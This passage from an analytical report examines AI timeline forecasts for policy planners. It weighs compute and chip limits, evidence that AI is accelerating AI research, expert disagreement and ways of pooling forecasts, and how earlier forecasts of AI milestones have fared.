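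Part of the gap may be an artefact of how the ECI is calculated. It estimates all models' scores together, so old scores change when new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September and 169 in November. Measured from 169, Claude Fable 5.2 gained 5 points in eight weeks, compared with the 2 expected from the trend. The extra 3 points are about the margin of error for one model. Results for two models from different companies are harder to dismiss than a result for one, but it will take several more releases to show whether the slope has changed.

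### Limits on compute

The most predictable cause of a slowdown is money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $600 billion annually in 2028 and reach about $2.5 trillion in 2029, roughly Italy's GDP. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast to pay for this, so spending growth will very probably slow before 2030.

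Chip production may limit the growth of compute at about the same time. Once the leading companies can't take a larger share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip supply, about 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

There is less evidence that electric power or data will stop the trend this decade. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, examined limits on compute, power and data and judged that each could probably be overcome. Large data centres take about two years to build, so a new power shortage would mainly affect sites due to open after 2028. A data shortage is harder to date because the shortage may be of practice tasks with checkable answers, and companies disclose little about the stage of training that uses them.

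The move to reinforcement learning may also have given a boost that cannot be repeated. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1 percent of a company's training compute, and its share grows fivefold each year. It reaches 25 percent after two years and would pass 100 percent during the third. From then on, it can grow no faster than total training compute. If this shift caused most of the acceleration since 2024, progress should slow towards its earlier rate in 2027 or soon after. It had not done so by November 2026, when METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

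### How many years a slowdown adds

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments. If companies expand training and experiments at the same rate, the model reduces to

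growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here e measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. The ratio λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Both are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The researchers tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated e at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

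They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays grow, and even AI that can do week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

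Those dates are already too late, since models reached week-long tasks in 2026. Recent growth in the horizon is also hard to reconcile with the equation. The horizon has been growing nearly twice as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025, but growth in training compute has not sped up similarly. Under the equation, this could happen only if companies had greatly increased their compute for experiments.

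The rule is still useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown alone. If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would grow at 57 percent of its present rate (log 2.5 / log 5), and its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 6.3 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. For comparison, the third column shows a trend in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

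| Task length | Steady trend | Trend speeds up | Compute slows at once | Compute slows in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | June 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 | June 2027 |
| One year | July 2028 | March 2028 | November 2029 | July 2028 |
| Ten years | July 2029 | September 2028 | August 2031 | January 2030 |

If the slowdown begins in late 2028, it would not affect the first two milestones and would delay the third by only six months. A forecaster who expects these milestones soon therefore has little reason to worry about limits on capital or chips. If the present trend overstates real ability, as some think, more of the progress has to happen after 2028, and the same slowdown would delay the milestones by years.

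Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more hardware. Their model rules this out because it treats compute, rather than research labour, as the bottleneck.

### AI speeding up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether AI labour has started to matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the work, which ended on 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and test results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

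METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. When it includes other developers' models, its estimate is only 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers move faster. Midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer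 from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

The redactions matter because the public and private accounts have differed before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

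Public ECI scores support the acceleration, but the rate they give on their own depends heavily on the end date. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is only 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could have shown a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Claude Fable 5.2 is further evidence of acceleration, since it scored 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5 after five months, when the old rate would have given about 5.

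Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Capability comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

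If better AI speeds up researchers, the process could compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life".

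A rival explanation involves no feedback. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

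The industry's revenue growth has sped up in this way. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and the combined rate rose because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

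OpenAI's latest scores could help decide between the explanations, because a late start with reinforcement learning cannot explain a second acceleration at OpenAI. Its best score rose about 16 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then at a rate of about 22 points a year until GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But if recalculation of the index accounts for 3 points of the later rise, as the change in GPT-6 Astra's score suggests, the rate is 16 again and there was no second acceleration. The public scores are not yet enough to determine whether there was one.

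Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts a figure on the objection about experimental compute, and gives AI less than half the credit instead of METR's 80 percent. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the company buys more compute for experiments in step with AI's boost to labour, labour accounts for 55 percent of the effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent leaves about 44 percent. Separating labour from compute matters for a forecast because a company has to keep paying for compute and will run into limits on capital and chips, even if one can argue that the extra purchases belong to AI's share because AI caused them.

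Anthropic's rate should settle or fall in 2027 if reinforcement learning or extra compute caused most of the change, but keep rising if AI is speeding up AI research.

### Government action and agreed limits

Governments can also stop a trend. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, which is about a sixth of the time the time horizon takes to double. The episode is evidence that a government can act quickly, but because the order applied to models that already existed, it doesn't indicate how long a halt in development would last.

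Companies may themselves agree to slow down. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) its researcher Jared Kaplan argued that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

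If companies adopted such limits in 2027, nobody could calculate the delay from past data. A forecaster can add a pause of fixed length to the forecast, but if a limit lasts until safeguards are adequate, the arrival date depends on safety research and on who judges the safeguards.

### Which breaks a model can absorb

Some breaks change only a number in the forecaster's model. Others require a different model.

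| Possible break | Rough date | What the forecaster has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or chip supply limits compute | 2028 to 2030 | A lower growth rate and a date when it begins |
| Gains from reinforcement learning run out | 2027 or later | A return to a slower trend |
| A government withdraws models briefly | Any time | A probability and a length |
| AI speeds up its own development | Perhaps since late 2025 | An equation in which AI does research |
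| Companies accept limits tied to safeguards | 2027 at the earliest | A model of safety research and politics |

The first three can be modelled as parameters with probability distributions. For the ten-year task, suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to the steady trend, 30 percent to a compute slowdown in November 2028 and 20 percent to one that starts immediately. The milestone then has a 50 percent chance of arriving by July 2029 and an 80 percent chance by January 2030. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, it arrives in August 2031. The question is still Level 2 if the planner trusts these weights, and records of spending, chip output and construction give some grounds for choosing them.

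Putting wider ranges on a model's constants doesn't help when the model lacks the mechanism that matters. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, no choice of constants makes the horizon's growth speed up while research compute grows at a steady rate. A forecaster using it in 2025 could have looked cautious by putting generous ranges on every constant, and still have given almost no chance to an acceleration driven by AI labour.

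The forecaster can add a second model that includes AI labour and give each model a weight, as supporters of a single wide distribution would. This produces a usable number, but the number depends mostly on the weights, and even the people who saw the redacted data are very unsure what the data mean. This meets the "do not know" condition for deep uncertainty, because the analysts do not know which model is right. That could change if several companies published how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve. The strength of the feedback would then be one more parameter to estimate.

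How much the choice of trend matters depends on how far ahead the planner looks. In the earlier table, every trend puts the arrival of month-long tasks between June and December 2027, so a planner can treat that date as a matter of risk without deciding which trend is right. For ten-year tasks, the dates run from September 2028 to August 2031. All of them fall within a ten-year programme, so an agency running one can ignore the difference, but for a three-year programme the choice of trend determines whether it finishes before AI can do such tasks. The table also leaves out limits tied to safeguards, which could delay the later milestones by an amount that can't be predicted from any trend in compute or capability.

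## What disagreement among experts shows

Planners who cannot tell which trend will hold often ask experts, and the experts disagree. Vaguely defined milestones explain part of the disagreement, but experts remain far apart even when answering the same question. People who favour planning without probabilities conclude that AI timelines meet the "cannot agree" condition for deep uncertainty. Supporters of using a single probability distribution reply that planners can combine the experts' answers.

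### How far apart the answers are

Adamczewski summarises the individual answers to the survey of AI authors, which range much more widely than the combined dates. In the table, 15 percent of answers fall below the low figure and 15 percent above the high one.

| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI has a 50 percent chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
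| Years until full automation has a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of full automation within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The first row, counted from 2023, spans 2030 to 2073. Some respondents may have read "every task" more strictly than others, but answers about a single familiar job also varied widely. For the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30 to 90 percent.

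The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, which narrowed the margin of error around the average, but Grace and colleagues caution that the individual predictions had not converged. Many researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the same survey, 44 percent said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and only 10 percent said "a lot".

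The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves, with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. On some questions the experts gave a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers could separate each expert's own uncertainty from the differences between experts. Across all of these questions, differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation and each expert's own uncertainty for 49 percent, so about half of the variation would have remained even if the experts had settled every dispute.

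The panel was very divided on some questions. In 2025, the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put it above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. AI reached this milestone in 2026.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a fairly strict definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25 percent chance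 by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century, those figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. This moves the date with even odds from 2050 to about 2057. The years 2039 and 2065 describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, and the experts also differ from one another.

The question is also about when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives. Similar wording had already led to a mistake in the panel's first results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, and it presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress very unlikely. According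 to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report, and titotal, the critic of the 2025 timeline model, published a full account of the error.

### Whether discussion narrows the gap

Experts might disagree only because they have not heard each other's arguments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to discuss threats to humanity. They worked in teams, and each team wrote a summary of the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. Grace and colleagues give the group sizes and the median forecasts that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

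| Group | Participants | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Specialists in AI | part of a group of 59 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | part of the same 59 | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI specialists' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few specialists, but Sarma and colleagues report that the two sides still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. Missing information is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because the participants had heard the other side's reasons and weighed them differently.

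The tournament is weaker evidence about arrival dates, because people can agree on when AGI will come and still disagree about whether it will kill them. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave AGI the same 80 percent chance as the experts did, and their median year was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. The panel had different members and answered a different question, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the tournament's participants disagreed mainly about the danger of AI rather than its timing.

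The panel also shows that the same news can push forecasters in opposite directions. In the nine months between the two rounds of its question on how much AI will matter by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved. But about three quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15 percent went up by more than a level and 11 percent went down by more than that.

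### Why informed people differ

Sarma and colleagues sort expert views into three groups. The descriptions are ideal types, and many people hold a mixture.

| Group | Examples | Main belief | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Dario Amodei, the *AI 2027* scenario | Present methods will reach AGI with more compute and with AI's help in research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus | AGI needs new ideas beyond scaling | Mid-2030s to 2040s, or 2050s and later for the most sceptical |
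| Economic sceptics | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI may improve quickly but will spread slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build the next generation of AI, which will then do the same. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by predicting text, because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. He has proposed a different design, which learns abstract representations of the world by observing it. Marcus is more pessimistic and doubts how far deep learning itself can go.

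Experts can expect human-level AI at similar times for different reasons. In October 2024 LeCun said that it would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, not far beyond the early 2030s that some scaling maximalists expect. Comparing only these dates would understate the disagreement, because the two sides would react very differently to the same event. If a very large training run produced disappointing results, a scaling maximalist would have to move the date later, whereas LeCun would have expected those results.

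Some evidence fits both views. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed concerned well-specified tasks. Scaling maximalists can see this as the start of the feedback they expect between AI and AI research. But some paradigm shift advocates think current systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them. They can accept METR's figure and still argue that AI is improving faster at work that will never lead to AGI.

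Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such runs to raise benchmark scores, so it is more useful to ask whether models also improve at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of steps. Nobody has yet designed a test that cleanly separates real generalisation from clever reuse of the training data. The dispute over economic effects may be even harder to settle, because sceptics predict fast adoption with little visible effect on national statistics, and a technology that later transforms the economy might look the same in its early years.

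A planner cannot predict an expert's view from their profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. In the survey of AI authors, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to when researchers expected HLMI, but those with a first degree from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others. A university's location seems unlikely to give researchers evidence about when HLMI will arrive, so some of the disagreement probably reflects background and outlook instead.

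### Pooling two camps

A planner who decides alone can choose a rule for combining experts' forecasts into a single probability distribution, so disagreement among experts does not by itself make the planner's uncertainty deep. Whether that distribution is useful depends on how the forecasts differ.

Suppose half the experts expect AGI around 2029 and the other half around 2055. The table gives each camp an invented distribution, starting in 2027, and averages the two.

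| Arrival | Early camp | Late camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 90% | 2% | 46% |
| 2032–2036 | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| 2037–2046 | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| 2047–2063 | 1% | 60% | 30.5% |
| After 2063 | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |

The pooled probability passes 50 percent around the start of 2036. Neither camp thinks arrival between 2032 and 2036 is likely. An agency that planned to have its safeguards ready by 2036 would almost certainly be too late if the early camp is right, and about 20 years ahead of time if the late camp is right.

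The problem is using the median, since the agency can still plan sensibly from the full distribution. A safety programme that ends in 2031 has a 54 percent chance of finishing before AGI, and one that ends in 2036 has a 49 percent chance. The five extra years lower the chance by only five points, so the longer programme is the better choice if it would be worth at least 11 percent more. Neither camp's forecast would lead the agency to that answer for the right reason, because the early camp thinks both programmes will probably be too late and the late camp thinks both have plenty of time.

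The result also depends on how the planner combines the forecasts. A common alternative to averaging probabilities is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The early camp's 90 percent for arrival by 2031 is odds of 9 to 1, and the late camp's 2 percent is odds of about 1 to 49. The geometric mean is about 0.43 to 1, or 30 percent, compared with 46 percent for the simple average. If the late camp lowered its figure to 0.2 percent, the simple average would hardly change, but the geometric method would give only 12 percent. Adamczewski recommends this method only if the planner can take extreme forecasts at face value. It would not work at all on the survey of AI authors, because so many respondents' fitted distributions were practically at zero or 100 percent.

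On some questions, researchers do split into two camps. Adamczewski found that one large cluster put the probability of full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another put it near 100 percent. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were spread out but less sharply divided, so a pooled median summarises them more fairly. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of individual answers alongside the pooled curve, which would let planners see which kind of disagreement they face.

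### Whose opinions go into the pool

Weighting experts equally treats the number in each camp as meaningful, but that number depends partly on whom the organisers invite and who replies. In the survey of AI authors, the share of people working in industry was only 61 percent as large among those who replied as among those who did not, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the results much. Choosing experts in other ways would make a larger difference. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of frontier AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while most of their panel rejected such early dates, so which camp is larger would depend on which of these groups was surveyed.

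In the two-camp example, small changes in the mix have a large effect on the median. The median is early 2041 if the early camp makes up 45 percent of the pool, and the end of 2031 if it makes up 55 percent. The chance of arrival by the end of 2031 changes much less, from 42 to 50 percent, which is another reason to plan with probabilities for particular dates instead of the median.

A large pool is also less informative than its size suggests if its members rely on the same sources and so make the same mistakes. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of

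n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 339 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but an error that everyone shares remains in the average however many people the organisers add.

Track records are a better basis for weighting experts' forecasts than headcounts, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Superforecasters have been accurate on short-term questions, mostly in geopolitics, while AI researchers know the technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or technical knowledge matters more. AI researchers as a group have tended to expect progress too late, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That is a reason to move the pooled date earlier, but it does not show which researchers to trust.

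Planners can start by weighting the two camps equally and change the weights as nearer questions resolve. Suppose the early camp had given an 81 percent chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the late camp 30 percent. Now that it has happened, the early camp's weight should rise from 50 percent to 81 / (81 + 30), or 73 percent. The pooled chance of AGI by the end of 2031 then rises from 46 to 66 percent. This calculation assumes that success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, is a fair test of each camp's whole view of AI. Someone who doubts that would change the weights less.

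This method works only if the camps make different predictions about the near future, and often they do not. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the general public how long a task, on METR's measure, AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. The groups differed much more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037. The end-of-year result will therefore do little to show which group to believe about eight-hour tasks.

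A committee can agree on the starting weights for the experts' forecasts and on the test questions before it knows the answers. If its members will accept the result, they have a shared distribution even though the experts still disagree, and the "cannot agree" condition no longer applies. The uncertainty may still be deep because they "do not know", if they doubt that any of the experts has the right model. If the members cannot agree on how to set the weights, perhaps because each can see which camp a rule would favour, pooling only replaces their disagreement about the date with a disagreement about the rule.

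## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Committees would agree on weights more easily if some forecasters had a proven record. Nobody can have one for AGI yet, but people have published probabilities for smaller AI milestones for several years, and enough of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened to give a first indication of how much to trust them.

### Calibration and coverage

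A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events they call 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. For dates and scores, the equivalent test is interval coverage, which means that about 80 percent of a forecaster's 80 percent intervals should contain the true value.

Both tests need many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten 80 percent intervals, six or fewer will contain the truth about 12 percent of the time, so a score of six out of ten is only weak evidence of overconfidence. It takes about 90 events that a forecaster called 70 percent likely to show that such events really happen 60 percent of the time. The questions also have to be independent. If one unexpectedly good model settles ten benchmark questions at once, they provide little more evidence than a single question would.

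Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If half of all milestones arrive on time, a person who answers 50 percent to every question is calibrated but can't tell one milestone from another. The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

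The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. Its writers graded the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. They hadn't given probabilities, so the 48 percent hit rate can't show whether they were well calibrated. It would mean they were too cautious if they thought each prediction had a 30 percent chance, and too confident if they thought each had an 80 percent chance.

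### The older record

Predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and few came with probabilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reviewed 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were hard to tell apart from those of non-experts and from those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

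Forecasts that always put AI 20 years away can be coherent, though people often take them to mean that dates are worthless. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always have a median arrival date 20 years ahead. But that person has learned nothing about AI's progress in the meantime, so the forecast is of little use to a planner.

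In recent forecasts, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has shortened. In the surveys of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues compare, the median forecast was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

The best-documented test of forecasts over several years comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants also answered short-range questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome.

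| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters made one large mistake rather than four. They misjudged the rate of improvement, which AI timelines also depend on. Their forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen only if the outcomes were independent.

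General pessimism about technology doesn't explain why these forecasters underestimated AI progress, because they overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend. So over two or three years, a planner can start from a trend line with little loss of accuracy, and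 forecasters have not yet shown that adjusting it by judgment helps.

### One year ahead: 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 participants with what happened.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
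| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
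| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Many participants had less progress left to forecast than the table's starting values imply. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model had already scored 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath.

The median forecast fell below the result in five of seven cases, which is unremarkable because a median should do so about half the time. The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. Some participants expected companies not to disclose high Cybench scores, because they would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

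Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline, since revenue at the end of 2024 was really about $6.4 billion. But many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the right baseline would have given only $19 billion.

Survey participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three questions are far too few to show that the participants were poor forecasters. Their estimate for biological risks was low because they doubted that models would give novices meaningful help, but by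 Epoch AI's reading GPT-5.2 did.

These participants were not typical experts. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff who agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413.

The 2026 round of the survey closed in January, and nobody can score it until the year ends. Some other forecasts for 2026 already have partial results. In January Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. If those figures were calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten. In mid-August Planned Obsolescence counted two clear successes, playing a Pokémon game at least as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest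 problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel was probably a third, and a publishable mathematics paper was ambiguous. Planning a 100-guest wedding was still far off. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but a calibrated forecaster might also see two to four successes with four and a half months left.

The expert panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 became outdated much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that METR published a reading of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as on the illustrative curve used earlier, November's work-week reading implies an 80% horizon of about ten hours. That would be about three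 times the experts' figure for December, and past the eight-hour mark they expected to be reached in 2030. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.

### A long-standing mathematical problem

In autumn 2026, AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Ashish K., 2026) describes students asking whether mathematicians still have a future. At least three groups had forecast something like this, each with a different event in mind.

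| Forecasters | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can solve one problem from a list "without more input from humans" | 50% by 2050 |
| Metaculus, question opened in 2024 | AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves one or "substantially" assists, and the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

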